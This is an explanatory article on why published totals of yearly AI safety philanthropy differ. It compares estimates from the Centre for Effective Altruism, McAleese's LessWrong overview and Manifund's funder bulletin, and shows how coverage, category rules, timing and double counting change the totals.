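# Why published estimates of yearly AI safety philanthropy differ

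## What a yearly total counts and how far the published ones differ

Catastrophic-risk AI funding, which most people in the field call AI safety funding, is money given to reduce the chance that advanced AI causes a very large-scale disaster, including human extinction. Several writers and organisations publish a headline total, a single figure for all such giving in one year. One figure for 2017 is $9 million, while expected giving for 2026 across one list of funders adds up to about $1.85 billion. Much of that increase is real, but totals also change depending on which donors and grants are counted. Two estimates for 2024 on the same web page differ by $78 million.

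### Who gives the money

In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe people and organisations that try to mitigate extreme AI risks through private philanthropy. An early member was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. In 2005 it began working on the dangers instead. A small group of private donors funded the early work. Campos and Schiff distinguish this sector from AI ethics, a movement concerned mainly with bias, transparency and inequality, but acknowledge that both are concerned about manipulation, misinformation and lost jobs. A grant for misinformation research could therefore belong to either category.

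The largest funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has funded AI safety since 2015, as one of more than a dozen causes. Coefficient Giving (2025) announced the new name on 18 November 2025 and kept the same mission and main donors, so a 2023 figure for Open Philanthropy and a 2026 figure for Coefficient Giving belong to one series. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest of funders kept by the charitable crowdfunding platform Manifund, puts its giving at $409 million for 2025, or 72% of the bulletin's total for that year.

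The other donors are much smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants for them to make. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations and made small grants, often to individuals, until it closed in August 2026.

Many funders keep a grant database, a public list of their grants with recipient, amount and date. One entry in Open Philanthropy's database, *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, records $2,381,609 for two rounds of a training programme under a single award date, May 2024. Open Philanthropy filed it under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", although the database also has a "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" category. Anyone who adds up only the AI category misses this grant. Databases can also omit grants. Manifund notes that a $160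 million grant Coefficient Giving announced in July 2026 does not appear in its public list.

Totals of giving usually leave out most of what AI companies and governments spend on safety. Companies pay for safety researchers and computing but publish no list of grants, so outsiders have to guess the amount. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on the forum LessWrong updated in January 2025, used the size of safety teams and typical salaries to guess that four companies spend about $32 million a year, and listed that sum separately from funders' grants. Governments publish their awards, but these are often too broad to use. For example, a £117 million British programme for doctoral training in AI covers health, defence and the creative industries as well as trustworthy AI.

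Coefficient Giving gives an economic reason to treat private giving separately: competition pushes AI companies to spend too little on safety, because they quickly gain the rewards of more capable AI while the risks are distant and fall on other people. Some money is hard to classify as either private giving or other spending, however. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* describes a fund that is backed by AI companies but invites proposals from researchers, as a foundation would. Manifund's table excludes that fund, as well as computing that the chipmaker NVIDIA values at $250 million over five years, but includes the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

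### What people use the totals for

Yearly totals are mainly used in arguments about neglectedness, the claim that a problem receives few resources for its size. *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses poverty as an example. All countries together give under $200 billion a year in overseas aid, while 800 million people live in extreme poverty. The United States spends $1.7 trillion on welfare at home, where about 40 million people live in relative poverty. Coefficient Giving judges neglectedness by how much philanthropic money a cause already attracts, because a dollar achieves more, other things equal, where others give less. A yearly total informed its work on lead poisoning. Philanthropists were giving only $10–15 million a year to the problem, less than 1% of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria, though lead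 kills about as many people. Coefficient Giving then assembled a group of donors who committed over $125 million.

80,000 Hours applies the same test to AI. Its problem profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) compared the roughly $50 million spent in 2020 on reducing the worst AI risks with the billions spent on making AI more capable. A current 80,000 Hours overview, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, still calls the work neglected.

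Donors and job-seekers use the figures more directly. Manifund writes for people who want to get funding, give it, or work in grantmaking, so it also lists each funder's staff numbers and whether applications are open. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) used its estimates to advise on giving and careers within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. It estimated that AI received $40 million in funding in 2019 and, after adding a value for people's labour, 13% of the movement's resources. A 2020 survey of people in leading roles in the movement had suggested an ideal share of 28%.

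The accuracy needed for such a use varies widely. If the true funding figure were $80 million, AI's share would rise only to about 18%, and the gap would remain. But the same estimates put biosecurity at $41 million, and an error of even a few million dollars is enough to change which of the two fields received more funding.

### The published figures

The last two estimates are older. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly on the risk from superintelligent machines. The forum overview quotes a range for 2020 that the philosopher Toby Ord gave in his book *The Precipice*.

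| Source | Published | Year covered | Amount | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | February 2017 | 2017 | $9 million as the forum overview quotes it; $10.5 million in the study | Forecast of organisations' budgets |
| 80,000 Hours | August 2021, from an estimate of early 2020 | 2019 | About $40 million | Largest funder's three-year average, plus guesses for other donors |
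| Ord, *The Precipice* | 2020 | 2020 | $10–50 million | Author's range |
| *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* | Updated January 2025 | 2023 | $80.3 million (arithmetic) | Grants of three funders |
| *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, comments | Data added with the January 2025 update | 2024 | $111.2 million | Grant data, with some company and government money |
| *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, comments | Undated reader's table | 2024 | $189 million | Projection |
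| Manifund | Version of 1 November 2026 | 2025 | $566.2 million (arithmetic) | Sum of funders' rows |
| Manifund | Version of 1 November 2026 | 2026 | $1.852 billion (arithmetic) | Sum of expected giving |

The amounts marked as arithmetic are sums of published rows. For 2023, the rows are Open Philanthropy at $46 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund at $4.3 million. Manifund gives no total for either year and warns that some money may appear in more than one row. Its 2026 column mixes targets, estimates and grants already recommended, and includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving.

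Giving by the three funders counted in both years hardly rose between 2023 and 2024, although the total in the table rose by nearly 40%. Those three gave $63.6 million, $13.2 million and $4 million in 2024, or $80.8 million in total. The remaining $30.4 million comes from entries missing from the 2023 total, including $10 million from the National Science Foundation and $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI. The increase therefore mostly reflects a change in coverage, the set of funders whose money a total includes, rather than a trend in giving.

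The jump to 2025 is harder to interpret. The total rises about fivefold, and three quarters of the increase comes from one funder, listed as Open Philanthropy for 2024 ($63.6 million) and Coefficient Giving for 2025 ($409 million). The 2024 figure covers a selection of AI safety grants, whereas the 2025 figure covers everything in two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. Some of the difference must be growth, but the table alone doesn't show how much.

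Figures for a single year can also change after publication, even once the year is over. An earlier 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed expected giving for that year of $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The November version lists $200 million for Longview and $64 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In two weeks of September 2026, the recorded 2025 giving of one Coefficient Giving fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff had redated or reclassified grants. A total from a source like this means little without its data date, the day someone read the page.

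### The sum behind a total

All these figures, however rough, are attempts at the same sum:

**Total = sum over funders and grants of (amount × share that qualifies × share belonging to the year) − money counted twice + an allowance for giving the counter did not see**

An estimate's coverage is the set of funders it includes. Each grant from those funders has a qualifying share, a number between zero and one for how much of the grant counts toward the total. This share depends on the category boundary, the rule for what counts as catastrophic-risk AI work. Estimators usually count a grant in full or not at all, but there are exceptions. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* judged that about two thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants concerned AI safety, so it counted $4.3 million of the $6.67 million the fund gave in 2023.

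How much of a grant is counted in each year matters because large grants often run for several years. In 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre. Counting the grant when it was awarded puts the whole $11 million in 2021, while spreading it evenly over the grant period puts $2.2 million in each year. The Centre for Effective Altruism used budgets instead, because it wanted to count money when the work was done.

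Double counting comes mainly from regrants, which are grants made with money that another funder on the list has already given. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. The forum overview subtracted such transfers from Open Philanthropy's figure before calculating the total. Including recipients' announcements can also cause double counting. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports a research organisation's funding commitments for 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others, but that money should already be in the donors' own figures if those are complete.

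The allowance at the end is usually the least certain number. 80,000 Hours guessed that donors other than Open Philanthropy gave $30 million a year to long-term causes and the movement's own upkeep, then divided that amount among causes based on impressions. Others extrapolate the total from a known part, such as one funder's giving or half a year of grants. Omitting the allowance amounts to an estimate of zero, which is almost certainly too low.

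A made-up case with three grants shows how much these choices can change the total. A large donor gives $6 million to a university laboratory for two years of work on AI risk, and $4 million for one year to a small fund that supports work on both AI risk and pandemics. The fund grants $2 million of this to AI researchers and spends the other $2 million on pandemics. Ida and Paul each want the total for the year in which all three grants were made.

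| Item | Amount | Ida | Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large donor to laboratory | $6 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| Large donor to small fund | $4 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Small fund to AI researchers | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Money counted twice | | −$2 million | −$2 million |
| Total | | $10 million | $5 million |

Ida counts each grant in full in the year it is awarded and follows the donor's database, which classifies the $4 million as AI. Paul spreads the laboratory's grant over its two years, and he counts only half of the $4 million because he has read the small fund's accounts. Both subtract the regrant, and neither has reason to think there are other donors. Ida's total would fall to $7 million if she adopted only Paul's rule for years, or to $8 million if she adopted only his rule for categories.

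Suppose nobody makes a new grant the following year. Paul records the laboratory's second $3 million and Ida records nothing, so over the two years Paul's total is $8 million and Ida's is $10 million. The difference in timing has cancelled out, but the totals still differ by the $2 million for pandemics, which Ida counts and Paul doesn't. Adding more years would not remove that difference.

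## Adding up grant databases: the forum overview

Stephen McAleese published *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* in July 2023 as a guide for people seeking funding for AI safety work. To show readers the size of the field, he added up grants from funders' databases. Dozens of later forum posts and comments link to the overview, some as recent as June 2026. McAleese updated it in January 2024 and January 2025, changing some of the figures for past years, so quotations should give the version.

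### How McAleese builds the total

McAleese counts research that aims to reduce risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He leaves out work on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation, and limits the analysis to funds connected with effective altruism and to leading AI companies.

The grant data come mainly from four funders: Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the FTX Future Fund, which operated for less than a year. McAleese processed their databases with a short program and charted the yearly totals in a spreadsheet. Adding up the amounts is easy once someone has decided which grants to include.

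The overview's text gives no rule for choosing rows from Open Philanthropy's database. Keeping only the AI category would include $203,959 to help start AI Safety Hub. That filter would miss $4.5 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, because Open Philanthropy filed that grant under capacity building, along with the MATS training grant.

The share of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that McAleese counts also varies, from about half for 2022 to two thirds for 2023. He subtracts Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund, then adds up the remainder by year.

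His definition mentions only research, but he also counts other grants, including $250,000 for the Campaign for Responsible AI and $490,000 for a summer programme that taught machine learning to up to 100 students. Applying the definition literally would give a lower total.

The chart leaves out most smaller funds, academic grants, individual donations and companies' own spending. The January 2025 version has an "Other" column for some large cryptocurrency gifts, including $15 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $25 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. It still excludes a $665 million cryptocurrency gift that the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. That gift is nearly twice the total of about $348 million that an early version of the chart shows for 2015 to 2022.

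McAleese's spreadsheet also smooths the yearly totals, because Open Philanthropy's large multi-year grants make them jump around. An early version had $43.2 million for 2017, $4.3 million for 2018 and $63.8 million for 2019. The smoothing is an exponential moving average:

**Smoothed total = α × this year's total + (1 − α) × last year's smoothed total**

The weight α is 2 ÷ (N + 1), where N is roughly the number of years in the average. McAleese first set α at 0.33, which corresponds to five years. After a reader questioned the formula, he chose four years, or an α of 0.4. The early version's unsmoothed total for 2022 was $118.7 million. Smoothing reduces it to roughly $70 million with the first weight and $80 million with the second. A figure taken from the smoothed series could therefore be about $40 million or more below the grants recorded for that year.

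### The figures for 2022 to 2024

The figures for 2022 appear in the July 2023 version of the overview, and those for 2023 appear in the January 2024 version. McAleese gave the figures for 2024 in a comment when he made the second update.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | $46 million | $63.6 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | $30 million | $13.2 million |
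| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million | $4.3 million | $4 million |
| Three funders together (arithmetic) | $85 million | $80.3 million | $80.8 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | | |
| Total (arithmetic) | $117 million | $80.3 million | $80.8 million |

The three continuing funders' combined giving was almost the same each year, but only because their changes offset each other. Open Philanthropy's figure fell by $27 million in 2023 while the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rose by $23 million, and both changes partly reversed the next year.

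The figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund also changed for years that had already ended. In July 2023 McAleese wrote that the fund had given about $30 million to AI safety since 2019, and that its first round of 2023 came to about $13 million. Six months later he put the total since 2019 at $53 million, of which $30 million was for 2023, leaving $23 million for 2019 to 2022. The earlier figure for those four years was about $17 million if the first total included the 2023 round, and about $30 million if it didn't. The figure therefore either rose by about $6 million or fell by about $7 million.

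McAleese seems to have changed which grants he counted between the two versions. The average Survival and Flourishing Fund grant fell from $390,000 to $274,000. Dividing the totals by those averages gives about 77 grants in the first version and 193 in the second, a large increase for half a year. He explains one addition to the fund's 2023 figure, Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that was also funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn and planned to give $5 million in its first round.

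The second update is easy to misread. A note at the top of the January 2025 version tells readers that it reflects all available data from 2024, but the sections on individual funders still describe 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund's section even keeps a forecast that the fund would spend $8.4 million in 2024, with over $5 million going to AI safety. It actually granted $5.4 million, of which McAleese counts $4 million. The new figures are in the chart and in this table from the comments:

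| Source | 2024 | McAleese's note |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $63.6 million | |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $13.2 million | All its grants came to $19.86 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million | All its grants came to $5.4 million |
| National Science Foundation programme | $10 million | |
| AI Safety Fund | $3 million | |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $9.9 million | |
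| Future of Life Institute | $5 million | Estimated from programmes announced in 2024 |
| Manifund | $1.5 million | |
| Other | $1 million | |
| **Total** | **$111.2 million** | |

The Future of Life Institute's figure is the least well supported of the large ones because the institute had not yet published a summary of its 2024 grants. The Frontier Model Forum, which runs the AI Safety Fund, announced $10 million for the fund in October 2023, and McAleese counts $3 million in 2024. The table has no row for companies' own safety teams, which a reader's $189 million projection in the same comments includes.

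### Two figures for the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. McAleese puts its AI safety grants at about $20 million from February to June and about $32 million from February to 1 August. He stops at 1 August because recipients had to return many donations made after 11 August, three months before the bankruptcy filing.

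The $20 million matches the fund's own accounts. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) lists 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 classified as artificial intelligence, worth $20 million. McAleese made the $32 million estimate from the fund's grant database, so the two figures could differ because of the extra weeks, because he counted grants that the fund had filed under other headings, or both.

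The extra weeks probably explain only part of the $12 million gap. The fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022), so it added about $28 million over the summer. Artificial intelligence made up 15% of the money in the June update, and at that rate the summer's grants would add only about $4 million for AI. To explain the whole gap, AI would have to make up at least 43% of the new money, and more if some summer grants came after McAleese's cut-off. That is possible, since the fund had about $25 million of likely grants waiting in June and some could have been large AI grants. But it is more likely that McAleese also used a broader AI category than the fund did. The fund had a separate "Effective Altruism" category worth $34 million, which could have included some grants for AI safety training or support.

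Using $20 million instead of $32 million for the FTX Future Fund would reduce the 2022 total from $117 million to $105 million. Even the lower figure could be too high, because some grantees may never have received their money. Including the $32 million also makes funding appear to fall by 31% between 2022 and 2023, compared with about 6% when the FTX Future Fund is excluded.

### Estimating what companies spend

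For companies, McAleese estimates what their safety teams would cost if they were nonprofits. He multiplies the number of people in each team by a typical salary, then doubles the result to cover taxes, benefits, offices, travel and computing. He bases the doubling on the tax returns of two nonprofits: total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

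The last column below is a check on his result. It multiplies the middle of each team-size range by his cost per person.

| Company | All staff | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | McAleese's range | Midpoint (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 1,722 | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million | $5 million |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million | $7.5 million |
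| Anthropic | 164 | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million | $15 million |
| Conjecture | 21 | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million | $3 million |
| **Total** | | | | | **$19–54 million** | **$30.5 million** |

McAleese's central estimate is $32 million, close to the $30.5 million from the midpoints. His cost for Anthropic is lower than his rule of doubling salaries implies, since twice $360,000 is $720,000. Doubling every salary exactly would raise the midpoint total to about $33 million, so the discrepancy has little effect.

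The overall range is narrower than the sum of the four companies' ranges, which would run from about $12 million to $73 million. McAleese used Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that repeatedly draws a random value from each range and adds the values together. The four values are rarely all at the top or bottom of their ranges at once, so an extreme total is less likely than an extreme value for any one company.

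The number of safety researchers affects the estimate much more than the salaries do, and it is a guess. McAleese took total staff numbers from LinkedIn but gives no source for the safety team sizes. Anthropic accounts for about half of the midpoint total, so an error in its team size has a large effect. If its team had 100 people, it would cost $60 million at his rate, nearly twice his estimate for all four companies.

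The $32 million is also an estimate for mid-2023, even in the version updated in 2025. In January 2024 McAleese changed Anthropic's venture funding from $1.5 billion to over $7 billion, but he left its staff at 164 and its safety team at 10 to 40 people. He thinks the estimate was probably too low even for mid-2023, because companies like OpenAI spend much more on computing than the nonprofits he based his multiplier on.

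### Estimating what universities contribute

The academic estimate depends mainly on which research counts. McAleese discusses Gavin Leech's argument that universities contribute about as much to AI safety as effective altruism does. Universities do a lot of research on related subjects, such as making AI systems more transparent and reliable. Even if only a small part of each project helps with risks from advanced AI, the total could be large.

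McAleese counts less, including only actual AI safety research by academics whose money comes from somewhere other than funds like Open Philanthropy, such as a doctoral student with a government scholarship. He believes most of the academic safety groups he lists get their money from those funds, so his total already includes it. His low estimate, which covers only academics connected with effective altruism, is $220,000 a year. His high estimate, which adds other academics, is $64 million, about 290 times as much.

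His best guess is about $1 million, near the bottom of that range. For 2023 he adds $10 million from the National Science Foundation's programme on safe AI, which makes $11 million. The programme seems to cover robustness, detecting unusual inputs and understanding how models work internally. Leech discounts research on these kinds of subjects, but McAleese includes the programme in full. He therefore counts almost none of the related research that universities do with general funding, but all of it when the money comes through a programme with safety in its name. A consistent discount would probably raise the $1 million figure and lower the $10 million one.

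### What happens when the other money is added

The July 2023 version included a second chart of money from outside the main funds. McAleese estimated this at about $45 million for 2023: $32 million from companies, $11 million from academic research, $1 million from members of Giving What We Can and $1 million from other individual donors. Giving What We Can members, who pledge at least 10% of their income to charity, gave $22.7 million in 2021. About 10% of this went to charities focused on the long-term future, and McAleese assumed that a little under half of that share was for AI safety.

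He later removed the $45 million sum and the second chart, but kept the individual estimates and added two new funds. Adding them to the three main funders gives the following totals for 2023:

| Money added | Amount | Running total (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Three main funders | $80.3 million | $80.3 million |
| Company safety teams | $32 million | $112.3 million |
| Academic research, including the National Science Foundation | $11 million | $123.3 million |
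| Giving What We Can members | $1 million | $124.3 million |
| Other individual donors | $1 million | $125.3 million |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | $10 million | $135.3 million |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | $145.3 million |

The best figure for 2023 from these rows is about $125 million, 56% more than the three funders gave. The last two funds were announced only in October and December 2023, and McAleese's table counts their grants in 2024. Including them in both years would count much of the money twice.

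A few million dollars of the $125 million may still be counted twice. Giving What We Can members can donate through the Long-Term Future Fund, which is already in the total, and Open Philanthropy provided a quarter of the National Science Foundation programme's money. But the uncertainty in the estimates is much larger than this overlap. Adding the low ends of the company and academic ranges to the three funders' total gives about $100 million, while adding the high ends gives $198 million. Neither figure includes the National Science Foundation's $10 million or the individual donors.

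Government money could make the total higher still. McAleese describes the £100 million that the British government announced in April 2023 for a taskforce on advanced AI models, but he leaves it out of his list of other sources. Counting all of it in 2023 would roughly double that year's total.

Adding the same $32 million for company teams to his 2024 total would raise it from $111.2 million to $143.2 million. But the $32 million is based on staff estimates from 2023, and companies probably spent more in 2024.

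### Readers' objections to the definition

Readers disagreed about whether McAleese's definition was too broad or too narrow. The overview opens by describing AI safety as a field that aims to prevent bad outcomes from AI and make sure it benefits humanity. One reader objected that this covers far more than AI safety, which he limited to a branch of research and development and the activities that support it, such as training and grantmaking. He suggested putting governance, activism, information security and companies building safer technology in a wider category called "AI risk mitigation". McAleese kept the opening sentence in both updates.

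That reader was right that the opening sentence doesn't match the total. The sentence would cover a campaign against biased hiring software, but McAleese's more detailed definition excludes such campaigns. Correcting the mismatch could raise or lower the total. A strict definition of "AI safety" would remove governance groups that the Survival and Flourishing Fund supports, while a total for "AI risk mitigation" would need to include money from many funders he never examined.

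Another reader asked whether some work on AI ethics should count. Research on mass unemployment, autonomous weapons or political deepfakes might help prevent social unrest or war between major powers, either of which could make an AI catastrophe more likely. The reader expected this work to be hard to separate from the rest of AI ethics, but wanted to know what proportion was relevant.

McAleese replied that work on these nearer-term problems is valuable, but that they are more visible and so probably less neglected. He also thinks the possibility of an existential catastrophe matters much more, though he acknowledged that this depends partly on how much weight someone gives to humanity's long-term future. He gave a similar reason for concentrating on funds connected with effective altruism, saying he was more confident that their work was important and neglected.

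This is a reasonable way to choose grants for a guide to funding, but it causes a problem when people use the total to argue that AI safety is neglected. McAleese left out some work partly because he thought it received more attention, which lowers the total. The total can still show that the work he counted receives little money, but not that efforts to prevent an AI catastrophe are neglected overall, because it leaves out some of the better-funded work that might help.

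## Choosing which funders to count and removing money counted twice

McAleese listed funders and added up their grants. The alternative is to list the organisations doing the work and add up their budgets. Seb Farquhar did this in a 2017 study for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and that study is the source of the $9 million figure for that year. The two methods miss different things, and a list of funders is more likely to count the same money twice.

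### Adding up recipients' budgets

Farquhar identified organisations working explicitly on AI safety from their own descriptions and from what people in the field told him. He found that almost all the work in 2014 was done at two places, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had a programme on the subject. When only part of an organisation's work concerned AI safety, he estimated that share from its projects.

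The copy of the study that CEA posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives these figures, in millions of dollars:

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research at universities | 0 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.48 |
| Technical research at companies | 0 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.10 |
| Technical research at nonprofits | 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.84 | 2.08 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
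| Ethics, outreach and rationality training (arithmetic) | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.26 |
| **Published total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |

Farquhar called the 2017 figures a very loose guess. His study also gives $10.5 million for that year in a chart heading. For the charts, he assumed that the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs rationality training, would spend $1 million, but the table leaves its 2017 spending blank. This difference explains all but $0.4 million of the gap between the two figures.

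Neither figure is a total of philanthropic giving. The $9.09 million includes $2.10 million of company spending, which Farquhar estimated at $300,000 a year per researcher, implying seven researchers. Without that spending, the forecast is about $7 million.

An early version of McAleese's spreadsheet, which lists grants, had $43.2 million for 2017, nearly five times Farquhar's forecast. One grant probably explains most of the difference. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017 through their foundation. A total of grants would include all $30 million if the grant qualified as AI safety. Farquhar counted only the time OpenAI's researchers spent on safety. He thought OpenAI had at most one or two safety researchers at the end of 2016, which would come to well under $1 million at his cost per researcher.

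Budgets also avoid most double counting, because each dollar appears in the budget of the organisation that finally spends it. For example, Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded a strategy research centre at the Future of Humanity Institute through the Future of Life Institute. Farquhar listed the centre once, under the Future of Humanity Institute, whereas a list of funders could include the same money under Musk, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Farquhar still warned that there was so much regranting that he may have missed some.

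Farquhar's method requires someone to know every recipient. He left out researchers who worked on related subjects, such as verification or transparency, for reasons other than AI safety. His forecast also included no money for a new centre that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was setting up, or for the Future of Life Institute's next round of grants. Knowing every recipient is harder now that there are far more of them. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes small grants, has awarded 1,276, almost all in 2026.

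A list of funders is quicker to make because a few donors give most of the money, but it misses any donor the compiler doesn't know about or chooses to omit. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* names five main supporters for FAR.AI's 2025 funding. Two of them, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, have no row in Manifund's table of funders, but FAR.AI's own accounts would include their money.

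### The funders Manifund counts

Manifund starts from funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The version of 1 November 2026 has 13 rows, including one for Manifund itself. Several of the funders are new or little known:

- Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also funds animal welfare and makes investments.
- The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, mainly for work in Europe and Asia.
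- Lightcone Commons is a platform where several funders choose grants together and split the cost.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) makes fast grants with money from several donors.
- Schmidt Sciences is the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt.
- The GTR AI Safety Fund belongs to a Berlin foundation that the investor Jan Beckers set up with his sister.
- The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026.

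In the table below, a count is a sum of grants that a funder has made, announced or recommended. A plan is a funder's own target or forecast, and a guess is Manifund's estimate. "Reported" means someone stated a past total without listing the grants behind it.

| Funder | 2025 | Evidence for 2025 | 2026 | Evidence for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | Count from two public grant lists | $1 billion | Plan, from a post |
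| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | No grants | $250 million | Guess |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | Reported in a staff member's post | $200 million | Plan, from a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Reported on a forum page | $100 million | Plan, stated as an upper limit |
| Astralis Foundation | Blank | | $100 million | Plan, from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | Count of recommended grants | $64 million | Count of recommended grants |
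| Lightcone Commons | $0 | Not yet launched | $45 million | Plan, from its website |
| AISTOF | $15 million | Guess | $40 million | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | Count, from an announcement | $20 million | Guess |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | Count of $9,516, treated as zero | $11 million | Count to 1 November, scaled up to a year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Blank | | $10 million | Guess |
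| Manifund | $6 million | Count from its own data | $8 million | Count to 1 November, scaled up to a year |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2 million | Count from a grant database | $4 million | Plan, from money left when the old fund closed |
| **Total (arithmetic)** | **$566.2 million** | | **$1.852 billion** | |

Counts make up $461 million (81%) of the 2025 total but only $83 million (4.5%) of the 2026 total, even including the amounts added to reach a full year. Most of the 2026 total (78%) comes from plans, meaning what funders said they would give.

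Coefficient Giving's $1 billion plan is the most important one to check. Its two grant lists showed $287 million for 2026 in the November bulletin. Manifund names three more awards missing from those lists, worth at least $240 million together. That makes about $527 million, a little over half of the plan, although there could be other unpublished grants. The plan also covers catastrophic risks in general, not only those from AI.

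Manifund's guess of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is less certain. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, its programme covering AI safety, biosecurity and related subjects, but by November it hadn't published a list of them. Manifund's figure allows for further grants because the foundation planned to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year.

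Some of the smaller figures look doubtful too. Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, or about €7–17 million a year, and Manifund counts roughly $10 million for 2026. But he launched the fund in mid-September, so it would have had to give a full year's money in three and a half months. For AISTOF, Manifund's bulletin lists $40 million for 2026, while the estimate in Trace, a grant database Manifund also runs, is $25 million.

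Astralis probably gave money in 2025, although its entry for that year is blank. It states in a job advertisement that it raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, but does not give the dates. If some of those months fell in 2025, the total for that year is too low.

Even a count of recommended grants may include money that recipients never get. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, but $9.71 million of this is matching pledges, which recipients get only if they raise enough from other donors. For example, $719,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR.AI was conditional on matching. If no recipient had met the conditions, the fund's $35 million for 2025 would have fallen to about $25 million.

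### Funders outside the table

Manifund describes 12 more funders and programmes under the heading "Not included". It gives no general rule for leaving them out, and size doesn't explain every omission. The Future of Life Institute published eight grants for 2025 totalling $7.08 million, more than either Manifund or the Long-Term Future Fund gave that year. Adding those grants would raise the 2025 total by about 1%.

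Other funders on the list would be hard to include in a total. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations, gives grants of up to $3 million but publishes no yearly total. NVIDIA has promised computing power rather than money. The company Mercor has promised $5 million for safety research, which can cover experts' time on its own platform as well as researchers' costs. AI Forge is a US government programme. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund has announced no grants on its website, although it is putting about $2 million into Lightcone Commons.

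It can be right to leave out a funder that has announced a large sum. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once said it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found that this seemed not to have happened, and the statement is no longer on the fund's website. Someone relying on the old announcement would add $20 million to every year's total.

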